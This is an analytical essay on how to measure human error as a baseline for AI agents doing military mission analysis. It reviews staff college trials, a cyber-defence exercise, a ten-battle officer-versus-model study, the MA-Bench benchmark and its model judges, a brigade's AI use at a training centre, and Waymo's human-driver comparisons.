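One agent read every document and listed tasks, constraints, facts, assumptions and risks. Another dealt only with the enemy and the terrain. A third combined their results into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, which is roughly the executive officer's job. The last agent turned all this into slides without access to the original order, so it could not notice anything the others had missed.

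The fourteen students took about five hours and the pair took two. The students' four and a half hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal add up to five and a half hours. The pair's two hours include no rehearsal, so the fair comparison is probably five hours against two. If all fourteen students worked throughout, they spent 70 hours of labour between them, while the pair spent four.

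Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depend on maps and diagrams. The agents could describe an obstacle map in words but could not draw it, and the intelligence section scored 30 percent. If the overall score is a simple average, the 90 percent figure leaves out between a third and half of the briefing, depending on whether the visual slides scored zero or 30 percent. The agents' briefing also had no risk assessment, which the organisers blamed on gaps in the instructions.

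### When the human briefing is the answer key

In this trial, 100 percent meant an exact match with the human products. But Weist and Kepley also judged the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students' versions. Under an exact-match rule, a clearer statement should lose marks because it differs from the students' version. Weist and Kepley do not explain how they scored these statements or mention any independent grader.

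The more serious problem for measuring human error is that the answer key came from the students' own work, so they could not be marked wrong. If all fourteen overlooked a task, it was missing from the key too, and an agent that found it would get no credit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound analysis of the bridge attack must contain 40 items. The students find 34 of them, and the agents find 36, including 31 of the students' 34. Scored against the students' work, the agents get 31 out of 34, or 91 percent, which makes their analysis appear slightly worse. But the agents found 90 percent of the full list, while the students found 85 percent. Agents that copied the students' list, including its gaps, would score 100 percent against the students' work.

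Let h be the share of required items that the people found, and e the share of those items that the machine also found. The machine's true share of all required items then lies between e × h and e × h + (1 − h), because it may have found anywhere from none to all of the items the people missed. If h is 85 percent and e is 90 percent, the range is 76.5 to 91.5 percent, so the machine could be anywhere from 8.5 points worse than the people to 6.5 points better.

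People and models can also miss the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 exercise in which Army officers training as strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The lead facilitator noticed that neither the students nor their AI tool, which ran on GPT-4o, brought up Taiwan. Grading the tool against the students' papers would not have penalized this omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take the case as evidence that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, but it doesn't show a difference between the tool and the students, since both missed Taiwan.

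In another game that month, a team asked the same tool for a plan before making its own. The players took half an hour to realise that the plan ignored limits on resources. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Human work is a poor yardstick for a machine if the people doing it have already seen the machine's answer.

The 60 percent score is also hard to interpret because only one human staff took part. A second group of fourteen students would not have matched the first exactly either. The agents' score would be close to normal if two student staffs typically agreed on 70 percent of a briefing, but far below normal if they agreed on 95 percent.

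### Four other designs

Sarjakivi and Moilanen's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compares agents' plans with the choices of 17 teams in a cyber-defence exercise. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) had six officers and three models analyse the same ten battles. *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), by Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate of the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, describes a year in which students there planned with a language model. Three captains wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point about their brigade's use of AI at a combat training center.

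| Trial | Task | People | Grader | Main numbers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army staff college | Mission analysis briefing | 14 students by hand, 2 with agents | No independent grader described | 60% match, 90% without visual slides | GPT-4.1 equivalents, with instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Cyber defence | Plan for defending a country's networks | 17 exercise teams | Three experts, who scored only the agents' plans | Best agent 7 out of 10 | GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
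| Ten battles | Analysis of both sides and the outcome | 6 officers | Two officers who did not know who wrote each answer | Officers missed 13–21% of the facts, models 16–25% | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 |
| Marine Corps college | Four planning exercises | A small number of students | None | Surveys and usage rates only | Not named |
| Army brigade | Three brigade orders | The brigade's staff | None | About 23 hours per order | Not named |

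All the models in the table came out in 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the machine scores are probably out of date. New models do not make human scores outdated, but only the ten-battle study produced any.

### Seventeen teams whose plans nobody scored

Locked Shields is a NATO exercise in which teams defend a fictional country's military systems and infrastructure against cyber-attack. In 2025 all 17 defending teams received the same scenario and order, which produced many human answers to one problem, whereas the Army college had only one. Sarjakivi and Moilanen could not get the teams' written plans, so they reconstructed the main choices from reports the teams wrote after the exercise. These choices may differ from what the teams had planned.

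The researchers built five versions of a planning agent, ranging from one with only a short prompt to one with reference documents, hand-picked background and a war-gaming tool. They ran each version three times on each of the three models and kept the most complete and coherent of the three answers, an advantage the human teams did not have.

Three experts who had led their countries' teams and written those teams' plans then graded the agents' plans. The best version scored 7 out of 10 for overall quality and 80 percent for whether the plan was executable. (Three graders answering yes, partially or no could not give a single plan exactly 80 percent, so the figure is rounded or covers several plans.) The experts did not grade any human plans, so we don't know whether a typical human team would have scored higher or lower.

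The agent with the war-gaming tool did worse than the one without it, even though staffs war-game to catch errors. It was asked to improve the other agent's plan, but it concentrated on technical details that were partly invented and lost the complete list of systems to defend.

The comparison with the human teams covered a few choices, including team size. The agents proposed teams that were, on average, 85 percent smaller than the average human team, and the researchers concluded that agents were poor at allocating people. But the most successful human teams were 23 percent smaller than average, so the average was not the right size either. If the average team had 100 people, the agents proposed 15 and the most successful teams had 77. The agents' figure still looks much too low, but the error is smaller when measured against the most successful teams.

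Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models learned from old data, because teams in the exercise have grown more than tenfold in ten years. They also acknowledge that "a single right answer does not exist" for such a plan.

### Six officers and ten battles

The study by Doumanas and colleagues comes closest to measuring human error because its answer key did not come from the people it tested. Before looking at any answers, the researchers listed 30 facts for each battle, covering outcomes, decisions, later consequences, and conditions such as terrain and supply. Graders credited a fact only if the answer stated it explicitly. Experts also wrote the rubrics for MA-Bench, a test of models on mission analysis, but that test has no human score.

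The scenarios came from a company that publishes free material for hobby wargames. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models could not recall what had happened. The officers and models answered the same six prompts, which asked them to assess both sides, propose opening moves, simulate a debate between advisers, adapt to a surprise such as a supply failure, explain the outcome and criticise their own reasoning. The self-criticism did not count towards the score.

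Two military officers marked the answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They agreed on 91 percent of the facts. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. That is good for a judgement of this kind, though kappa was lower on some battles, down to 0.59.

The preprint, also titled *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), gives each participant's results. The table restates them as omissions (facts missed) and wrong moves (statements that contradicted the record).

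| Participant | Facts missed | Wrong statements | Average time per battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second lieutenant 1 | 19.1% | 9.7% | 2 h 40 min |
| Second lieutenant 2 | 20.5% | 8.7% | 2 h 34 min |
| Captain 1 | 16.5% | 10.5% | 1 h 45 min |
| Captain 2 | 13.1% | 7.7% | 1 h 21 min |
| Colonel 1 | 14.1% | 8.8% | 1 h 4 min |
| Colonel 2 | 15.9% | 8.3% | 58 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.2% | 8.0% | 55 s |
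| o3 | 17.1% | 9.2% | 2 min 27 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.7% | 12.8% | 2 min 49 s |

On average, the officers missed about one fact in six, and about one in eleven of their scored statements was wrong. The lieutenants, who had just left their academies, took longest and missed most, but with two officers at each rank, this pattern could easily be chance. The gap between the best captain and Claude is about nine facts out of 300, or one per battle, and the researchers did no significance tests. All nine participants picked the right winner in all ten battles, so scoring only that choice would have shown no human error.

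The error rates are good evidence that experienced officers leave things out even when they have as much time as they want. They are harder to apply to a staff, partly because these officers worked alone, while staff officers can correct one another. The researchers published the officers' answers and the lists of facts, so someone could count the facts that all six missed to see how many errors are likely to survive a group check.

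Explaining a battle also differs from planning one. An officer might leave a fact out of an explanation but still allow for it in an order. Some of the facts are outcomes a planner cannot know in advance, such as which side took an objective. Scoring them as omissions repeats a problem in the training-center records, where observers counted wrong predictions as failures.

At least two of the ten "historical" battles, a 1977 fight between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on the North German Plain and a 1969 Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia, never took place. The answer keys for those battles must rest on somebody's view of how an imaginary fight would go. The researchers also checked whether removing names had worked by asking the models to identify each battle. They took the models' failure as proof that the models were not relying on memory, but that check proves nothing for an invented battle.

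The models may have had an advantage too. They analysed each battle five times, and the researchers scored only the fifth attempt. Doumanas and colleagues write in one place that they chose the fifth attempt in advance, and in another that they chose it because its reasoning was the most complete. If they chose it for its reasoning, the comparison favours the models, because the researchers describe only one set of answers from each officer.

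### Planning exercises without a score

At the Marine Corps college, a few students could use a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and on usage data from the tool's supplier. They write that success was "never measured by whether students developed flawless plans", so the trial gives no error rate for people or for the tool.

The students used the tool most in mission analysis and less in later steps, often because they preferred to ask one another. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but they may have been the students who found it useful from the start.

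Students were also more willing to use the tool outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much keener on it when the exercise made him, for example, a logistics planner. In the final exercise, which had larger staffs, many students worked in their own fields and often found the tool's answers redundant. Using the tool to fill gaps in knowledge is sensible, but it means people rely on it most where they are least able to spot its mistakes. A trial that recorded each student's specialty and scored the plans could measure how much this affects the quality of the plans.

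### What a brigade reported about itself

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went to the Joint Readiness Training Center in April 2026. Its staff used AI tools to find the tasks and deadlines in the division's order and to draft mission analysis products and warning orders. For one defensive plan, the plans officer described the operation aloud for twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded him. Half an hour later, the staff had a first draft of the order. According to the Modern War Institute article, the staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each and left subordinates two thirds of the available time.

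In a June session with reporters, transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), the brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, said that his staff finished the order for the defence 72 hours ahead and spent a little over four hours on war-gaming on average. The staffs in Garcia's tally usually skipped war-gaming.

The two accounts differ on speed. Bell said the brigade could send out a warning order in under half an hour, while the captains say they published a complete one within an hour. They may be describing different orders, but a log of times would have resolved the discrepancy.

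Even if every figure is right, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI. The brigade had spent a year building its tools and training for the rotation, and practised staffs do better even without AI. No similar brigade planned the same missions without AI. The captains compare their pace with that of "most brigade staffs" but give no figures for those staffs.

The captains saw the tools produce wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to control movement) and plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Some time and distance calculations were off by 30 to 60 minutes. In the fictional bridge attack, a 30-minute error was enough to make the plan fail. The section chiefs caught these errors because they treated the AI's output as unchecked.

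This is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes such tools make, and that attentive officers can catch some of them. It doesn't show how often the tools made mistakes, because the captains give no counts and leave out any errors the section chiefs missed. The staff could have set a lower limit on the number of mistakes by comparing the AI's drafts with the published orders and counting the corrections.

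The brigade also kept AI out of course-of-action development. Bell said language models do not really understand three-dimensional space, and Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) took its headline from this judgement. The headline is too broad, because the brigade used the tools for mission analysis and writing orders, which are both part of tactical planning. The captains say the plans officer never asked the AI for a course of action, so the rotation did not test whether it could produce a good one. The ten-battle study gives Bell some support, since its researchers judged the officers better than the models at reasoning about terrain.

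The captains directly compare human and machine error only once, when they write that using the AI tool to search the division's order for tasks and deadlines was faster and "less error-prone than manual scanning". They give no error count for either method, though the claim may well be true. They could have tested it by having an officer search the same order by hand and someone else check both lists against the order.

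## MA-Bench: a planning test with no human score

The Army college scored its agents against the students' own briefing, so any mistakes the students made counted as correct. A better answer key would come from people who had read the documents closely and were not taking the test. Scale AI, which sells planning software to the US military, and another company, Data Machines, released such a test in October 2026. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes ten invented crises and 1,257 pass/fail requirements that experts wrote for them. Twenty AI models have been tested on it, but no human staff has.

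The MA in MA-Bench stands for mission analysis, as done by joint staffs, the headquarters that command forces from several services. Each crisis has a packet of ten to twelve documents that are incomplete and partly contradict one another. The packets range from about 36,000 to 243,000 characters. In one crisis, Gulf Guardian, the President has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. The model receives the whole packet with a single prompt and writes one brief under twelve headings, including tasks, assumptions, risk and known facts. The brief is limited to 3,000 words, and the judge sees nothing beyond that limit.

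The experts sorted the requirements into three tiers by how much reasoning each one takes. For 400, such as the no-fly zone, the packet gives the answer outright. Another 406 require the model to combine information from several places, and 451 require an inference, such as how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban regime.

Of the 1,257 items, 157 describe mistakes to avoid, such as stating as confirmed fact a moderate-confidence judgement that an Iranian proxy was responsible. The experts chose these mistakes in advance. A model that invents something they did not foresee may lose no points, because the judge (another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6) sees the items and the correct answers but not the packet.

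### How a brief earns its score

Each required item carries a weight of 9, 5 or 2, depending on its importance, and the worst mistakes carry a weight of minus 9. The formula is:

score = (weight of required items met − weight of mistakes made) ÷ total weight of required items

A perfect brief scores 1, and a bad enough one can score below zero. The table applies the formula to an invented brief on the bridge attack that contains one omission and one wrong move.

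| Item | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists seizing the bridge by dawn as an essential task | 9 | Met |
| Lists the search for demolition charges | 5 | Missed |
| Gives the number of vehicles that can cross in an hour | 2 | Met |
| States as fact that no second enemy company will come | −9 | Mistake made |

The required items have a total weight of 16, so the score is (9 + 2 − 9) ÷ 16, or 0.125. The score would have been 0.69 with only the omission and 0.44 with only the wrong move.

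The same brief met two of its three required items (67 percent) and got two of all four items right (50 percent). The results use all three measures, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge performance. For example, a blank page would score zero under the formula but get about 12 percent of all items right, because it makes none of the 157 mistakes.

### What the twenty models scored

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first, meeting 62 percent of all items and 59 percent of the required items. The table shows six of the twenty models.

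| Model | Weighted score | All items right | Required items met | Wrong moves per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 61.8% | 59.1% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 58.3% | 55.3% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 56.2% | 52.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 53.4% | 48.9% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.340 | 40.9% | 36.2% | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.302 | 37.8% | 32.2% | 4.5 |

Because the test has only ten crises, the 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 0.08 on either side of each score. Muse Spark's interval runs from 0.504 to 0.646 and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.411 to 0.556. The test can therefore distinguish models at the top of the table from those at the bottom, but not models ranked next to each other.

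Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled the results of sixteen of the models to see which requirements were hard. The models met 58 percent of the requirements stated outright in the packet, 49 percent of those that called for combining information and 33 percent of those that called for an inference. They did best on constraints (72 percent) and worst on the commander's critical information requirements (31 percent), the questions a commander needs answered before making a particular decision. They met 42 percent of the requirements for specified, implied and essential tasks, which the rest of a plan depends on.

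Each of the twenty models averaged between three and five wrong moves per brief, out of about sixteen that the experts had listed for each crisis. The models went wrong most often in the section on known facts, where they made the listed mistake 44 percent of the time overall, typically by treating an unconfirmed report as a fact.

The researchers searched the judge's written reasons for keywords and classed about 60 percent of the failures on required items as omissions, 8 percent as incomplete answers, and under 2 percent as incorrect or unsupported answers. They could not classify 28 percent this way, so the share of omissions could be as high as 88 percent.

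The figure also leaves out the listed mistakes. Including the roughly 2,300 that the judge found would lower the share of omissions to about 56 percent. Either way, the test has seven required items for every listed mistake, so it has many more chances to catch an omission than a wrong move. Comparing the rates is safer. The models failed 54 percent of the required items and made 27 percent of the listed mistakes.

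Some of the omissions come from the word limit. The average crisis has 110 required items, which leaves 27 words for each. When the researchers removed the limit, eighteen of the twenty models scored higher, and the average gain was about 0.1. Claude Opus 5 had exceeded the limit in 27 of its 30 briefs, so the judge scored those briefs without their endings. Without the limit, it rose from third place to first, with a score of 0.699.

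A model that could have met a requirement but ran out of space has failed to put the important things first. Prioritizing is fair to test, since commanders have little time to read. But failing at it is a different weakness from not finding the fact at all, and a human staff with the same length limit would also have to leave things out. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed the scores of five models by at most 0.08, in no consistent direction.

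### Why a fluent brief hides what is missing

A paragraph in one of the Gulf Guardian documents lists seven governments that might help, along with the UN refugee agency. In its first brief on this crisis, Claude Opus 5 cited that paragraph three times and listed negotiating with the partners as a task, but it called them only "willing regional partners" and never named a country. Another of its three briefs on the crisis named all seven, so the model was able to find the names and fit them in.

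Someone checking the citations would have found nothing wrong with the first brief. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong moves, because a knowledgeable reader can object to a wrong move stated on the page. To notice an omission, the reader has to already know what should be there or go back to the documents, which is much of the work the brief was supposed to save.

Missing inferences are even harder to notice. In the same brief, the model listed the regime's weak points in one section and called for releasing evidence of the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, the idea the commander's approach depends on. An experienced reader may make that connection without thinking and not notice that the model didn't.

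A model's fluent writing makes this worse. A tired officer's unfinished analysis often has blank headings and notes to check something later, but a model writes complete sentences under all twelve headings whether or not it has covered the material.

The grading is strict, though, and some briefs that a staff could use will fail. If an item has several parts, the model must include all of them. A planner with a 90 percent chance of including each of the eight names (the seven governments and the refugee agency) would include all eight only 43 percent of the time (0.9^8). Human staffs would also lose marks under this rule, and a score of 62 percent might look less poor next to theirs.

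### Four planners who graded but did not write

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recruited human planners only as graders. Four people with credentials in joint military planning each graded the same ten model-written briefs on nineteen items per brief, for 190 verdicts each. Like the model judge, they saw the correct answers but not the packet.

The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more graders, to measure how much the planners agreed. The calculation starts with the share of pairs of graders who gave the same verdict on an item. Four graders make six pairs. All six match if all four graders agree, three match if they split three to one, and two match if they split two to two. The observed agreement is the average of this share over all items.

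Fleiss' kappa then allows for chance, as Cohen's kappa did in the ten-battle study:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The four planners' kappa was 0.42, which is moderate. If they answered "no" on about 60 percent of the items, which roughly fits their majority verdicts, two of them would agree by chance 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A kappa of 0.42 then means they agreed about 72 percent of the time.

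The two officers who marked the ten-battle study agreed with a kappa of 0.77. Their job was easier than the MA-Bench planners' because they mostly had to check whether an answer mentioned a fact, while the planners often had to judge whether a passage explained something adequately.

At 72 percent agreement, two planners grading a 126-item brief would disagree on about 35 items. If each was stricter on about half of those, their totals would be close. If one was stricter on all of them, the totals would differ by 28 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst models. A human score from a single grader would therefore mean little.

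These planners also had the answers in front of them when they disagreed. The experts who wrote the list had already decided what a sound analysis of the crisis should contain. Another group of experts might well have written a different list, and the kappa does not measure how different it would have been.

The planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts, and the judge, GPT-5.6, agreed with the majority on 78 percent of the other 164. When the researchers counted the judge as a fifth planner, the panel's kappa went from 0.42 to 0.41, so GPT-5.6 grades about as consistently as another human would. But the counts behind the percentages show that the agreement was uneven.

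| Type of item | Verdicts with a majority | Failures according to the planners | Failures according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required items | 122 | 73 | 71 |
| Mistakes to avoid | 42 | 7 | 19 |

The judge and the planners often disagreed about individual required items but found nearly the same number of failures, which supports the omission rates. However, the judge found almost three times as many mistakes as the planners did. If that ratio held throughout the test, the models would be making one or two mistakes per brief rather than three to five.

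The planners may not be right about these items. "Yes" is a good answer for a required item and a bad one for a mistake, and the graders' notes suggest that this reversal caused much of the disagreement. Forty-two verdicts are too few to tell how much of the gap is confusion. The number of wrong moves is still the weakest main result, and it matters most to a commander worried about a model inventing things.

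Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 also graded the briefs as a check. They ranked the models in nearly the same order as GPT-5.6, and none of the three judges noticeably favoured its own company's models. Agreement among the judges, with kappas of 0.61 to 0.70, was also higher than among the human planners. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges apply the list consistently. It could also come from habits that the models share, just as reviewers who relied on the same databases agreed about the target in Belgrade.

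The choice of judge affects the scores more than it affects the ranking. On the same briefs, Claude Opus 5 gave scores about 0.09 higher on average than GPT-5.6 did. Comparing people with models will therefore require using the same judge for both and checking that it doesn't treat human writing differently.

### Why there are no human briefs

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they left out human briefs because real planning documents are too sensitive to use and a planning team needs a week or more to write a brief. They spent their experts' time on the packets and the list of requirements instead.

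The time needed to produce a human score is a real obstacle. Writing one brief for each of the ten crises would take at least ten team-weeks and still would not show how much staffs differ. Secrecy is a weaker reason for the missing score, because it explains why the packets are synthetic but not why nobody wrote a human brief from them.

The researchers propose a small set of human-written briefs to "anchor the scale". Even a few would help, because nobody knows whether 62 percent is far below, about equal to or above what a competent staff would score. They also want experts to rate whole briefs against the packets, since nobody has shown that a higher-scoring brief is a better mission analysis. Such a study would have to settle how many staffs it needs, and which ones, and other tests face the same design question.

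Other people could write the missing briefs, because the researchers have released the packets, the list of requirements, the model briefs and every verdict. The release also limits how long the test will be useful, since planners who have read the list can no longer take the test fairly, and developers may train future models on it.

MA-Bench has no human score, and borrowing one from another test could mislead. The officers in the ten-battle study missed 13 to 21 percent of the facts, while the models in MA-Bench missed 42 percent of the items that the packets stated outright. Comparing these figures directly would suggest that models miss at least twice as much as officers do.

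But a miss rate depends heavily on the list used to score it. The two lists cover different problems, and a single MA-Bench item can require several facts at once. The three models in the ten-battle study, all from 2025, missed only 16 to 25 percent of its facts, so much of the gap probably comes from the tests themselves. A gap between officers in one test and models in another is therefore no evidence about which is better.

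No human results have appeared since the paper came out. In late October 2026, MA-Bench was not on the public leaderboards of Scale Labs, the company's research site, and no research post published there by 29 October discussed the benchmark or a human baseline for it.

Another test may have produced unpublished human data. Scale AI advertises 36 percent faster mission analysis on its website. *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), a news summary that also promotes a Scale AI eBook, attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" and reports that the planning teams' work was at least as good as that of control groups.

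The summary does not name the organisation or give any error rates, and a seller's claim without a published test is weak evidence. But if the test took place as described, someone has already graded the control groups' mission analysis. Those grades would be closer to a human baseline than anything in MA-Bench, provided the control groups worked without the software and the organisation published what it counted as an error.

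## Which human baseline to use, and how to measure it

MA-Bench has a carefully made answer key but no human score. The other cases have human results, but the people, tasks and graders differed from case to case.

| Case | Who planned | Time | Unit counted | Grader | Human result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training center in California, 1989–92 | 13 battalions, 5 brigades | A few hours | Observers' remarks | Observers with no standard form | War game held 29% of the time | Observers mostly wrote down faults |
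| Division and corps exercises, 1992 list | Staffs in about 20 exercises | Not given | Plans | Observers | 64% unsatisfactory | No definition of "unsatisfactory" |
| Iran rescue, 1980 | One task force | Five and a half months | One mission | Six senior officers, afterwards | 23 issues | Reviewers knew the mission had failed |
| Air campaign, 1999 | Target analysts and reviewers | Weeks for the embassy target | Targets | The government that ran the campaign | 1 wrong building in over 900 targets | Nobody counts unnoticed errors |
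| DASH, September 2025 (Breaking Defense) | US, Canadian and British crews | One hour | Options | Judges the Air Force did not describe | 48% workable | Unfamiliar problems and data |
| Army staff college, 2026 (Small Wars Journal) | 14 students | About 5 hours | One briefing | No independent grader described | 100% by definition | Students' work was the answer key |
| Ten battles, 2026 | 6 officers working alone | 1 to 2¾ hours per battle | Facts | Two officers who did not know the authors | 13–21% missed | Officers explained battles and did not plan them |

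No study in the table combines the best grading with the most realistic work. The ten-battle study used blind graders and a list of facts fixed beforehand, but each officer worked alone on a battle that was already over. At the training center, whole staffs planned against a live opponent, but observers recorded only what they happened to notice.

The error rates run from about 0.1 percent to 64 percent, but much of that spread comes from the unit counted, such as a single item or a whole plan. If a staff had a 2.5 percent chance of getting each of forty required items wrong, independently of the others, 64 percent of its plans would contain at least one error (1 − 0.975^40), so very different rates could describe equally careful people.

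The cases conflict more seriously on whether extra time prevents mistakes. Observers at the training centers often blamed short deadlines, but the Iran planners had months and still relied on a weather assumption that nobody had properly tested. The officers in the ten-battle study had as long as they wanted and still missed about one fact in six. Extra time probably helps a staff that is skipping steps, but the evidence that it stops people from missing facts is much weaker. A baseline study should therefore vary the time allowed and measure the effect.

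Averaging the rows would not cancel their biases, because some make people look worse than they are, others make them look better, and nobody knows by how much.

### Five candidates

A useful baseline describes what a headquarters would have without the agent, which depends on whether the agent would replace a staff or assist it. An army might also want a minimum standard for every plan, whoever writes it.

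One option is to judge the agent against doctrine instead of human performance, requiring it to find every task, state every assumption and put every course of action through the five tests. This standard stays the same however tired a staff is, and applying it doesn't require recruiting officers. But human staffs seldom meet it. In Garcia's eighteen units, no observer noted that a finished plan had enough detail, so a strict pass mark would have failed the people too. A commander therefore couldn't tell from an agent's failure whether officers would have done better.

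Doctrine is more useful for writing the answer key than for setting the pass mark. It can also supply a short list of things no plan may contain, such as artillery fire inside a no-fire area. That list would work as a minimum standard, provided human staffs have to meet it too.

There are many typical staffs to measure at training centers. The Army already sends whole staffs there and makes them plan while tired, against an opponent. Their average performance would be a fair guide to what the Army would gain by giving every battalion an agent as an assistant, because many battalions have new staffs.

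The existing records are a poor way to measure it, however. *Needs Emphasis Trends*, a list of weaknesses that training-center observers recorded, warns that a staff cannot develop a coherent plan unless its mission analysis briefing identifies all the tasks, facts, assumptions, available assets and requests for information. An observer could turn that sentence into a checklist and count what each briefing left out. Grossman warned of the statistical problems with using a single rotation, so the Army would need to do this over many. It would also have to decide which battle to count, because staffs improve during the two weeks of a rotation.

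An agent meant to replace a staff should be compared with a rested and practised staff. An army that replaces its staff gives up the chance to train it, and the money spent on software could have paid for exercises. If the agent beats only untrained staffs, training might fix the problem more cheaply. But few commanders have a rested and practised staff when they need one. A battalion that has just lost its operations officer would gain nothing from a rule that bars a helpful agent from its command post until the agent can beat the best staff in the division.

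For that battalion, the relevant baseline is the staff awake at 03:00 with an hour left to write an order. If their plan would be worse than the agent's, the commander should use the agent that night. But the same baseline is a poor basis for policy, because neglecting a headquarters, by giving it too few officers or letting them sleep too little, makes it easier for the agent to pass.

Dependence on software would make this worse. War on the Rocks warns that officers who always plan with software may find they cannot do the work by hand during a network failure. As officers lose practice, their unaided scores would fall, and the agent would look better each year without improving. An army could prevent this misleading comparison by measuring its staffs before issuing the agent and keeping that result as the standard.

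The fifth candidate is the performance of staffs that already use AI. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a Defense Innovation Unit program called Thunderforge has put planning agents into US Pacific Command and US European Command. A planner there who considers a more independent agent has to compare it with officers who already have AI help. This baseline suits a decision about moving from AI that assists officers to AI that replaces them, or a choice between two tools. But it changes with every software release, and it doesn't measure what the officers can do if the software stops working.

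To judge an AI agent, the Army needs results for the same kind of staff with and without it. According to the U.S. Air Force, the final demonstrations of the July 2025 DASH round used this design, comparing human-only with human-machine performance. The group without AI should still have ordinary software, so that the agent gets no credit for arithmetic a spreadsheet would have got right. *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support* (Fallesen, Carter and colleagues, 1992) found that most teams following a set procedure by hand made arithmetic errors, while teams with computer support did not.

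### The two drivers Waymo compares itself with

Developers of automated cars have faced the same choice. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars on the road with the average driver, but tests its software before deployment against a computer model of an attentive driver.

Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The company is reporting on itself, but it uses crash reports that a federal regulator requires and publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the calculation.

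To get the human figure of 3.77, Waymo counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use and adjusted the rate for the parts of each city where those cars drive most. It also raised the rate because, by a federal estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that last correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 percent.

A comparison of planners needs similar corrections. Observers miss some omissions, just as police records leave out some crashes, so an agent that logs every output will look worse than an equally accurate staff whose discarded drafts nobody kept. The mix of problems also has to match, because staffs that plan mostly river crossings and an agent that plans mostly road marches could have the same error rate but very different ability.

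The result also depends on which crashes count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), cites a 2024 comparison by Kusano and others over 7.1 million Waymo miles. The cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than people, but 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. The 2026 paper itself compares the types of crash that automated cars and people have. This method needs no mileage data, but it can't produce a crash rate. Most training-center records can't produce a rate either.

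*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for testing before release called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. The researchers fitted it to data from human drivers but concede that no real population drives this well, because everyone looks away at times. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 percent of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver reacting to someone else's mistake. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists similar models, including a Japanese model of a "competent" driver in a 2021 UN regulation.

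Waymo requires its software to match or beat the model within each group of related scenarios, since a good average can hide a weak area. For example, its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. An AI agent's performance could also be uneven, and it might plan airstrikes very well but river crossings poorly.

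Planners could build something like NIEON, the attentive driver model, by pooling the work of real staffs. If ten practised staffs analysed the same packet, the composite would include every item that at least one of them found and the experts accepted as necessary. No real staff would do as well, just as no real driver would match NIEON, which gets the best result of braking, swerving left and swerving right when a person would have to pick one. The composite would be a demanding standard for plans that a headquarters has weeks to prepare, but it would be unfair to a battalion with four hours.

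Drivers with electronic aids resemble staffs that already use AI. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people in the newest cars, which have driver aids, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer. So people in the newest cars made roughly 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. The choice of baseline changed little here because Waymo was so far ahead of both groups. It would matter far more for an agent only slightly better than an unaided staff.

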